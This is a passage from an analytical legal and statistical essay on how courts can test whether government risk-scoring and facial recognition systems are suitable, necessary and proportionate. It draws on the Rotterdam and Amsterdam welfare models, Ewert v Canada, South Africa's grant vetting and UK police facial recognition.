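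The training data were labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but Lighthouse Reports found that the "fraud" label also covered unintended breaches of the rules. The city told the journalists that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. The label is reasonably well suited to finding overpayments, which is part of that aim, but poorly suited to detecting fraud.

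Internal documents described the model as 50% more accurate than random selection, which most naturally means that it finds 1.5 times as many breaches (a lift of 1.5). In a random sample, the city had found some breach in about 21% of cases, so on this reading 1,000 investigations of high-scoring people would find about 315 breaches, compared with 210 from a random draw. The estimate is uncertain because around half the cases in the training data were breaches, and a lift measured on such data may not carry over to the whole population. The city's code also treated the top 10% of scores as high risk, whereas 1,000 people are about 3% of 30,000.

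The journalists also obtained the model's ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of blameless people whom the model flags, at every cut-off. The curve ran only slightly above the diagonal that represents chance. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Lighthouse Reports consulted, called this "essentially random guessing". If the lift really was 1.5, her description is a little harsh, because 105 extra findings per 1,000 investigations is a weak but not negligible effect.

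The training data were worse than one would expect from the performance figures. They mixed random checks with investigations that followed anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The model learned how to score people under 27 from only 52 examples, when about 880 would have matched the city's welfare population. Yet age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next one, and younger people received higher scores.

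Rotterdam said it suspended the model because the city's own assessments had found bias it could not remove. According to WIRED, outside auditors had also found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of the data risked producing biased results. Neither account gives weak performance as a reason for the suspension.

### What code and feature attributions can add

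Lighthouse Reports had nearly everything that people usually mean by access to a model: the source code, the trained model, a list of inputs ranked by importance, and the input data used for training, which the city disclosed by mistake. The city withheld the labels on privacy grounds. The journalists could therefore measure how much changing any input moved the score, but they had to rely on the city's own evaluation for whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often.

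More access of the same kind would not have shown whether the model served its purpose. Source code and feature attributions describe how the model calculates a score, but they don't include the results of any checks. An attribution showing that rent arrears added 0.1 to a score can be correct even if checks based on the model's scores never found an overpayment.

Code and attributions can, however, expose a **proxy**, an input that stands in for something else. About 20 of Rotterdam's inputs concerned language. The journalists made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as having poor Dutch and the other listing everyone as having good Dutch, and ran both through the model. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch. Rotterdam later acknowledged that these inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The finding gives a judge assessing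 suitability reason to ask whether the model has learned who breaks the rules or merely whom the city used to investigate. The journalists also found that people with the language code "0", which the city could not explain, were overrepresented among the high scores.

Attributions can also expose a **data leak**, which occurs when an input reveals the answer because staff recorded it after the check. For example, an input might count repayment letters. In old files it identifies overpayments almost perfectly, because the office sends these letters only after it has found an overpayment. In a new file the count is always zero, so the model will do very well in a test on old files and fail in use. An attribution would put the letters at the top of the list, where anyone who knows the office's routine would spot the problem. But a list with no suspicious inputs does not show that the model works.

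Code can give the false impression that a model was tested. Rotterdam's code contained a script that checked whether certain groups were overrepresented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. An expert who read only the code might have told a court that Rotterdam tested its model for bias.

### *Ewert*: tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners

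A model can work for the population it was tested on and fail for another. This was the issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had worked mostly with non-Indigenous people. The results influenced his security classification, requests for escorted absences and the service's recommendations on parole. The service had known since 2000 that the tools were in doubt. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

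Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the effect was slight and tolerable or profound. A 2013 study suggested that one of the tools, a psychopathy checklist, did predict reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The state's expert considered all five tools valid, but the trial judge gave that evidence little weight.

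So the court did not know how well the tools worked, and on that record Ewert won one claim and lost another. He won the statutory claim. Canadian prison law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take such steps, not that the tools were wrong. The state argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate and can only predict more or less strongly. The majority answered that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict strongly. To keep using the tools, it had to at least investigate whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required the service to keep accurate records of the scores, but not to research the tools.

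All nine Supreme Court judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Under section 7 of the Canadian Charter, which protects liberty and security of the person, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had "no rational connection" to the aim of predicting reoffending. The trial judge had thought the lack of evidence was enough to prove this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and added that a practice is not arbitrary merely because another would work better.

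The Canadian standard for suitability is the rational connection test from *Oakes*, and the government has to prove that it is met. The court never reached that test here because it found no Charter violation to justify. If the government had borne the burden of proof, the same gap in the evidence might well have counted against it. Ewert's victory was also narrow in practice, because the court declared that the service had broken the law but did not annul any decision about him. He would have had to challenge each one separately.

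### The South African grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with very little income. The social security agency vetted applicants automatically by comparing their names with government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and by asking banks how much money had come into each applicant's account. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month failed the bank check. The agency used fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the state still had to show that the rules identified the right people.

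In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala declared both the bank check and the database check unconstitutional. The judge held that "income" in the regulations means money received regularly from work, business or investments, but the bank check counted every deposit, including money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The databases were out of date and still listed people who had long since stopped studying or drawing unemployment insurance. The state called the bank check an "invaluable reform", but according to the judgment, the agency had described it in its own reports as a blunt instrument.

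The judgment contains no finding on how often the checks went wrong. The applicants relied on a 2021 report which estimated that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, and that these errors might account for almost all rejections, which would put the precision of a rejection close to zero. But the report based the 35% figure on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs. Nobody had checked the circumstances of a sample of rejected applicants.

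The High Court quoted a lenient test of rationality, under which the means must be related to the purpose but need not be the best available. It also quoted *Mazibuko* (2009), in which the Constitutional Court said that a government defending a social policy must disclose its research and the alternatives it considered. The state lost partly because the judge thought it was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The checks suited that purpose, but they failed because the court measured them against the purpose of the statute, which is to support people who cannot support themselves.

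The legal scholar Mark Gaffley interprets the case to mean that automated vetting is not inherently unlawful but that the state must monitor it (*Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, Wits University, 2026). The ruling may be overturned, as the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant.

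### Should courts ask for more?

Courts have mostly applied a very low standard for showing that a measure serves its purpose. The Hague court accepted SyRI as suitable without proof that its risk reports led to the discovery of fraud, and the UK Supreme Court accepted a plausible contribution to the aim as enough in *Shvidler*. Rotterdam's model would meet such a standard with a lift of 1.5, and probably also with a lift of 1.1.

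It makes sense not to demand a high lift. No single threshold could work for every system, because the maximum lift depends on the base rate. If half of all files contain an error, the lift cannot exceed 2, and if 1% do, it can reach 100. Whether a lift is high enough also depends on what happens to the people the model selects. A lift of 1.5 may be enough to justify sending a reminder letter but far too low to justify searching a home. The court should decide this at the fair balance step.

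Accepting a low standard of proof is much harder to defend. A few hundred random checks will usually show whether a useful model beats chance, and only the office can do them. If the court excuses the office from these checks, it will also have no figure for the benefit when it weighs the benefit against the harm. *Ewert* and *Mazibuko* both suggest that a court should ask for evidence without prescribing a result.

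A new programme has no results yet, so for the first year a court could accept a plausible reason for using the model, together with a dated plan to compare the model's selection with a random sample. A score may also deter dishonest claims, which the lift does not capture. But random checks deter people too, so an office that makes this argument would need some evidence that the score deters them more.

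## Showing that nothing less intrusive would do as well

A model can find far more errors than random selection would and still fail the necessity step, because another method might find as many while limiting people's rights less. The judge has to compare methods, so an explanation of one model is not enough. In Rotterdam, for example, age was the model's most important input, but that does not show how many breaches the city would have missed without it. A model trained without age might have drawn the same information from other inputs.

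The test can be written formally. Let *m* be the office's model and *A* the set of alternatives available to it. *E* stands for effectiveness, such as the number of errors found in 10,000 checks, *I* for intrusiveness, and δ (the tolerance) for a loss of effectiveness small enough to ignore. The model is necessary if *A* contains no alternative *a* for which both of these hold:

*E*(*a*) ≥ *E*(*m*) − δ and *I*(*a*) < *I*(*m*)

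The parties can argue about every term. Intrusiveness is the most awkward because it depends on several things: how many people's data the office uses, how sensitive the data are, how many blameless people undergo a check, and whether anyone can trace a mistake. An alternative that is gentler in one of these respects and no worse in the others is plainly less intrusive. If it is gentler in some and harsher in others, the judge has to weigh them.

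### Six alternatives to test

| Alternative | What it spares people | What the office should measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | Any analysis of their data to choose them | Errors found in the same number of checks |
| Simple rules, such as "income changed twice this year" | Use of most of their data | Errors found when the rules select from the same files |
| Fewer or less sensitive variables | Use of the data left out | Errors lost after retraining without them |
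| An interpretable model | A result that nobody can trace | Errors lost compared with the complex model |
| Human selection | Automated scoring, though someone still reads the file | Errors found, and who is wrongly selected |
| No selection system | All the checks it would lead to | Errors that clearer forms or reminder letters prevent |

A judge comparing a model with random selection may have to weigh different kinds of intrusion. The model in the previous section finds 3,000 errors in 10,000 checks, three times as many as random selection would. To find 3,000 errors at random, the office would have to check 30,000 households, and 27,000 of them would have done nothing wrong, compared with 7,000 under the model. Random selection spares everyone the scoring but puts 20,000 more blameless households through a check. The balance changes if the model is weak. If it finds only 1.5 times as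 many errors as random selection, roughly what Rotterdam's documents suggest, 1,500 random checks would find as many errors as 1,000 targeted ones. Random checks are also in dispute in the French case about a family-benefits score.

An office is most likely to forget the last row of the table, because a team assigned to build a model will usually compare it only with other models. If half the errors come from one confusing question on a form, rewriting that question may prevent more errors than any score can find.

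### A model with 60 variables and one with 15

To find out whether it needs a variable, the office can run an **ablation**, which means removing the variable, retraining the model on the same cases and measuring how many fewer errors the new model finds. Only blanking out the variable in the finished model usually overstates the loss, because the other weights stay as they were. The office should also try removing related variables together. The number of children and the size of the household carry much of the same information, so the model may find just as many errors when one is removed but many fewer when both are.

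Suppose that the current model uses 60 variables, including data about partners and children, and that an ablation yields a second model with 15 variables and no family data. The office checks 10,000 files selected by each. The large model's selection contains errors in 30.0% of files and the small model's in 28.5%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

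√(0.300 × 0.700 / 10,000 + 0.285 × 0.715 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0064, or 0.64 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the large model is better, but only slightly. With 1,000 checks of each model, the standard error rises to about 2.0 points and the interval runs from −2.5 to 5.5, so the small model could be better or clearly worse.

The second result shows only that the office has not found out whether the two models are equally good. That should still count against an office that bears the burden of proof, though a claimant may overstate the result by presenting it as proof that the models are equally good.

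The office can get an estimate almost as precise as the first comparison's with 400 checks instead of 20,000. It can run both models on all 200,000 files without checking anyone, and see where their selections differ. Suppose 8,000 files appear in both selections. These count equally for both models, so the gap depends only on the 2,000 files that only the large model picked and the 2,000 that only the small one picked. The office checks 200 files at random from each set and finds 40 errors in the first and 25 in the second. The estimated gap is (20% − 12.5%) × 2,000 / 10,000, again 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.73 points.

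Old records are a poor substitute for these checks because they contain outcomes only for files that an earlier method selected. An alternative that selects different files will select many that nobody has checked. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points to the same difficulty in lending, where a bank may see repayment outcomes only for people it lent to.

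A judge will probably find the difference easier to assess as a number of extra checks than as 1.5 percentage points. With the small model, at 28.5%, the office would need about 10,530 checks to find 3,000 errors, and in practice slightly more, because files further down the ranking contain fewer errors. The office is therefore using family data on 200,000 households to save a little over 500 checks a year.

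### Equally effective, or nearly?

Whether the 60-variable model passes depends on the tolerance, and the law gives little guidance on that. Under a strict reading of the German formula, "equally effective", the model would pass because it finds 150 more errors in 10,000 checks.

The EU Court of Justice has used looser wording. In an earlier case about fingerprints in passports, the court said it had not been made aware of a measure that was "sufficiently effective" and less of a threat, according to EU Reporter. It considered iris recognition but noted that the technology was less advanced. In its 2024 judgment on fingerprints in identity cards (case C-61/22), the court found a facial image alone less effective than a facial image plus two fingerprints because, as IEU Monitoring reports, ageing, lifestyle, illness or surgery can alter a face. The court declared the regulation invalid only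 because the legislature had used the wrong procedure.

Neither ruling states how large a shortfall would be too large. The passport case does suggest that a challenger should name a specific alternative and bring figures for it, since a court would struggle to compare a measure with an alternative that no one has described to it.

Canada's *Hutterian Brethren* case shows how much this test depends on the way the aim is worded. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence, and members of a religious community that objects to photographs wanted to keep their exemption. According to Carters' *Church Law Bulletin No.27*, the Chief Justice asked whether a less drastic means could achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The University of Toronto's summary explains that the government wanted a comprehensive database with photographs of all drivers. No exemption is compatible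 with that aim, even though the Chief Justice's wording seems to allow a slightly worse alternative. Similarly, a benefits office that defines its aim as finding as many errors as possible rules out every smaller model in advance. If its aim is to reduce wrong payments, the judge can ask whether the last 150 errors matter.

American discrimination law has produced the most detailed debate about tolerances. Under its disparate impact doctrine, a claimant must show that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the firm must then show a business need for it. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same need. This last step requires the same kind of comparison as the necessity test in proportionality review, and people have had to make it for real models. The doctrine is narrower, though, because it mostly concerns private employers,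 lenders and landlords and looks only at differences between groups, whereas necessity covers every kind of intrusion. In 2025 President Trump also told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found that American courts and agencies variously require an alternative to be "equally", "approximately equally" or "comparably" effective. Lenders have had to choose a figure themselves. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), three thresholds recur in practice, and they give different answers for the model with 15 variables:

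| Threshold | Does the small model qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Within one or two percentage points of the current model | Yes at two points, no at one |
| Within the confidence interval of the current model's performance | No after 10,000 checks (29.1% to 30.9%), yes after 1,000 (27.2% to 32.8%) |
| Better than an earlier version of the system | Yes, if last year's model managed 27% |

The second threshold gives the office a good reason to test, because the fewer checks it has made, the wider its interval and the more alternatives fall inside it. The third is attractive in court because the office itself once thought that level of performance was good enough.

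Some tolerance is unavoidable even where the law demands equal effectiveness, because no number of checks can prove that two rates are exactly equal. The office should set the tolerance before it sees any results and justify it in terms of its aim, for example in euros of wrong payments. If it chooses the tolerance afterwards, it will tend to pick one just small enough to rule out the best alternative.

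### Simple models that matched complicated ones

A court should not assume that a complicated model is more accurate than a simple one. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on 137 pieces of information about a defendant. On records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

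In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow from start to finish. Rudin objected to opaque models with an explanation attached because the explanation can misdescribe the model. Rudin also argued that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on tabular data with meaningful variables. One example was a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

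These findings do not prove that a simple model will do as well everywhere. Reoffending is hard to predict by any method, so a complicated model can improve little on a simple one. But an office can fit a points table to its own data in a day or two, so it has little excuse for not comparing it with the complicated model.

A simple model can also be as intrusive as a complex one, or more so. Rudin's rules include the defendant's sex, which many courts would find more troubling than a long list of harmless variables. An interpretable model with the same 60 inputs uses just as much personal data as an opaque one. But it lets staff and the people concerned trace a result and find mistakes in it, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considers this when assessing how serious an interference is.

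### Amsterdam tested its model against its caseworkers

Amsterdam built an interpretable model and compared it with human selection, which public bodies rarely do. Until 2007 the city visited every welfare applicant at home. Later, caseworkers referred applications that looked wrong to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of the cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select applications for investigation in place of the caseworkers.

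Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so people can see how each one affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

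The city defended the model on grounds of necessity. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, claimed that the model judged applications better than a member of staff, so fewer people would face an unnecessary investigation. In March 2022, a council of benefits recipients and advocates called the method disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and asked the city to stop. The city removed some variables in response, including age, but carried on.

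The team first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team also examined the caseworkers' choices and found that caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly select women and Dutch nationals.

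The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave files with errors less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for files without errors. Most of the difference by nationality disappeared. In internal tests the model was now 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

In 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 live applications through the new version. Lighthouse Reports, which had obtained the models and test results, found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

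The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The city could have avoided the extra investigations by raising the threshold, so they do not show that the model was useless. A fair comparison would have had the model and the caseworkers select the same number of files. The threshold less easily explains why the bias changed direction.

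Published accounts disagree about how well the pilot went. openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for the city's research, states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether there was a parallel comparison. Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old selection, leaving nothing to compare it with. The register entry may explain the contradiction. It describes an enforcement officer who checked applications after the model had labelled them, which is a human review but not an independent selection if the officer had seen the label.

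If nobody selected applications independently of the model, both the favourable and the unfavourable verdict rest on a comparison with applications from different people in an earlier year. A better pilot would have had caseworkers and the model each select from the same applications. Investigators would then have checked both selections, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing how each file had been chosen.

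Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. Council members agreed in April 2024. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had recommended ending the pilot, partly because the city had not shown well enough that the model was necessary or useful. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

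No court ruled on Smart Check, but a judge would have had more information than in the SyRI case, including evidence that the obvious alternative, selection by caseworkers, was biased. Amsterdam's own analysis had found this bias, and the city still went back to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. A claimant who proposes human selection as the less intrusive method should expect the office to test it as closely as the model.

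### Many models with the same accuracy

When an office trains a model, it gets one of many that would have performed about as well. This is called model multiplicity, and Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas gave an overview of it in 2022. It happens because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. If a model is right about eight people out of ten, the two it gets wrong could be any of 45 different pairs. Changing the random numbers used in training, the sample of cases or the list of variables can shift the mistakes from one group to another while leaving the total almost unchanged.

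Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model with the same accuracy almost always exists, and that it makes little sense to call the model in use "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found the alternative. High accuracy therefore does not show that an office needed the particular model it chose.

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, so it searched for a less discriminatory model by trying different combinations of inputs and different training settings. It found several with a smaller gap whose performance differed from the original's by no more than the uncertainty in Upstart's own measurements. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative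 would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The search took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. The two sides reached an impasse because they had never agreed how much loss of accuracy was acceptable.

Laufer and colleagues examined how far such searches can go, starting with the defence that fairness always reduces accuracy. They measured a model's usefulness as the share of true cases it finds minus a weighted share of the other cases it wrongly flags, and calculated the level above which a gap between two groups becomes unavoidable. For the benefits office, with two groups of 100,000 households, error rates of 12% and 8%, and equal weights, their formula gives a limit of about 0.98. The office's model finds 15% of the errors and flags 3.9% of the error-free files, so it scores 0.11. At a score that far below the limit, it is mathematically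 possible to avoid a gap between the groups. However, this does not show that the office can find a better model, because the formula assumes that every household's outcome is already known.

They also proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. This gives an office only a limited defence, because they also found an efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the best answer, at least with full information about the population. For simple linear models, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun showed in 2024 how to search for alternatives with an optimisation program while limiting both kinds of error.

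Laufer and colleagues also point out that anyone who knows the outcomes can construct a rule that looks perfect on past cases by memorising them. A claimant's expert who has seen the office's records could therefore, even in good faith, produce a model that beats the office's on those records but fails on new ones. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues would ask whether a court can reasonably expect the alternative to do as well in future. Because benefits offices receive new files every week, a judge can often do better by having both sides submit their models and having the office test them on files that arrive afterwards.

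Laufer and colleagues retrained models up to 100 times and kept the version with the smallest gap between groups. On a standard set of American income data, the gap for a decision tree shrank by 4.5 percentage points on new cases, with no significant loss of usefulness. For a random forest, which combines many trees, resampling the training data reduced the gap by about one percentage point and made the model slightly more useful. They found no significant improvement on a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny.

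### When the office has searched enough

An office can never prove that no better model exists if there are always more models to try. American lenders have raised this objection, and it applies equally to the necessity step. Accepted without qualification, it would make the step either impossible to pass or meaningless.

Black and colleagues answer that the law should require a reasonable search and a record of it. A firm would have to measure its model's effect on different groups, look for alternatives, and document when and why it stopped searching. The effort required would depend on the firm's resources, the methods others in its industry use, and the size of the disparity. In interviews reported in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few practitioners described developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others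 searched much less, and several complained that regulators had given no concrete guidance.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows when a developer can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer states in advance what it costs to train another model and what a smaller gap between groups is worth. If another model costs €500 and the office values one percentage point at €50,000, the developer may stop once it expects the next model to improve the gap by less than 0.01 points. The method calculates an upper limit on that expected improvement from the models trained so far, and the developer can show the result to a court. On credit and housing data, the expected gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several tests after fewer than ten.

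The judge should look closely at the value the office puts on a smaller gap, because a low value justifies stopping the search early. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of a training procedure the developer fixed beforehand. An office that retrains its 60-variable model 1,000 times has learned nothing about a 15-variable model unless its procedure includes one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across different kinds of model as well as among versions of one.

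A statistical test can check more directly whether an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents one that assumes no less discriminatory alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. With little data, the test will therefore rarely show that an alternative exists, which favors the office. A court that places the burden of proof on the state should ask how large an improvement the test could have detected before accepting a finding of no alternative.

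A documented search answers the objection well for variants of one model. The office should still test random selection, simple rules, a smaller set of variables and human selection, because that list is short enough to test in full. The record should be dated before the dispute and include the alternatives the office rejected, with their results. The office should not lose merely because a rejected model later turns out to be fairer. In one of the random forest experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the model that looked best during the search was also the best on new cases only 37% of the time. But if a claimant names a specific alternative that the office never tried, the office should have to test it. Checking a few hundred of the files that only one of the two methods selects will often be enough.

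## Weighing errors, unequal effects and human checks

A model can find what the office is looking for better than any less intrusive method and still cause harm that outweighs its benefits. To decide this at the fair balance step, a judge needs to know how many people the model wrongly selects, who they are and what happens to them. Overall accuracy shows none of this, and it is most misleading when the model is used to find something rare.

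### Eight correct alerts and a hundred wrong ones

Police forces use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in a crowd. A camera films everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with the photographs on a watchlist. The software gives each pair a similarity score and alerts an operator if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past and ten are on the watchlist. The software recognises 80% of those ten and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everybody else.

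| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| No alert | 2 | about 99,890 | about 99,892 |
| All passers-by | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only 8 of the 108 alerts are correct, a precision of 7%. The police could still truthfully say that the software dealt correctly with 99.9% of faces. Precision is low because other passers-by outnumber wanted people by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many more alerts than ten wanted people can. If *p* is the share of passers-by on the watchlist, *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

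precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With 1,000 wanted people in the same crowd, the same software would raise 800 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones.

Police forces now report false alarm rates far below 0.1%. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) recorded false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces. At that rate, the invented crowd would produce eight correct alerts and, on average, 0.3 false ones. Earlier results were much worse. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) records that 208 of 290 alerts between 2017 and 2018 were false. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in those two years, so as few as 0.04% of faces could have triggered a false alert, even though 72% of alerts were false.

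A party that receives an error rate should therefore ask which numbers the police used to calculate it. Western Australia's police counted nine wrong alerts in 1,380,882 scans and put the error rate at 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. Dividing by all scans gives the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alert. A judge also needs the number of alerts to work out how often officers approach the wrong person.

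An error rate measured with one watchlist may not hold for another. The software compares each face with every photograph, so a longer list creates more chances for error. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 800 people, while the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows lists of nearly 17,000 in early January. That record is a good model for disclosure because, for each deployment, it gives the threshold, the alerts, the false alerts, the outcomes and an estimate of the faces seen. In Ilford on 6 January, for example, the cameras captured about 18,285 faces and the system raised 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests. But the record cannot show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. To measure that, a force would have to put volunteers on a test watchlist and send them past the cameras.

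A low number of false alarms does not show that a measure is proportionate if its benefit is also small. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition, which produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

The judge also needs to know how badly each error affects someone. Most passers-by never notice the scan, and the software deletes their data at once. But near London Bridge in February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the summary of the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). A force should count scans,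 alerts, stops and arrests separately. A benefits office should do the same for letters, demands for bank statements and home visits.

### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. UK police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the software by age, sex and ethnicity. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, but that in limited circumstances it is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

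That summary omits the size of the difference. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, searches at a lower setting wrongly produced a match 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. An auditor who reported error rates by ethnicity and by sex, but not by both together, would have missed that nearly all the errors affecting Black people fell on women.

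Setting the match threshold is a choice between harm and benefit, because a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a more accurate version yielded fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. A judge should ask who set the threshold, when, and what that person knew about its effect on each group. Even a regulator may not have been told about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) expresses disappointment that the Home Office and police bodies had not mentioned it, despite regular contact.

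Small numbers make comparisons between groups harder. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, and the force called the imbalances in its results statistically insignificant. If the alerts were independent, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people by chance less than 5% of the time, unless Black people made up about half of everyone scanned. The Met's claim therefore depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned, or on some other comparison that the force would have to explain. Software also tends to confuse people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people can produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally good at telling people apart within every group.

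### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with plenty of data, an office has to choose which kind of equality it wants. The benefits office, for example, checks 10,000 of its 200,000 households and finds 3,000 errors. Suppose the households fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and errors are more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households | 100,000 | 100,000 |
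| Households with an error | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Households checked | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Checks that find an error | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 15% | 15% |
| Share of error-free households checked | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The model has the same precision and recall in both groups, but a household that has made no mistake is 1.6 times as likely to be checked in group A as in group B. The office could lower the rate of checks on such households in A and raise it in B until both reached 3.9%. If recall stayed at 15%, precision would then be 34% in group A and 25% in group B, so a high score would be weaker evidence of a mistake in B than in A.

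If base rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have equal precision, equal recall and equal false alarm rates across them, except in trivial cases such as a model that never flags anything. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved versions of this result, so better engineering cannot remove the conflict.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had labelled as higher risk 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of white defendants who did not. The supplier answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica and the supplier could both be right because they were using different measures.

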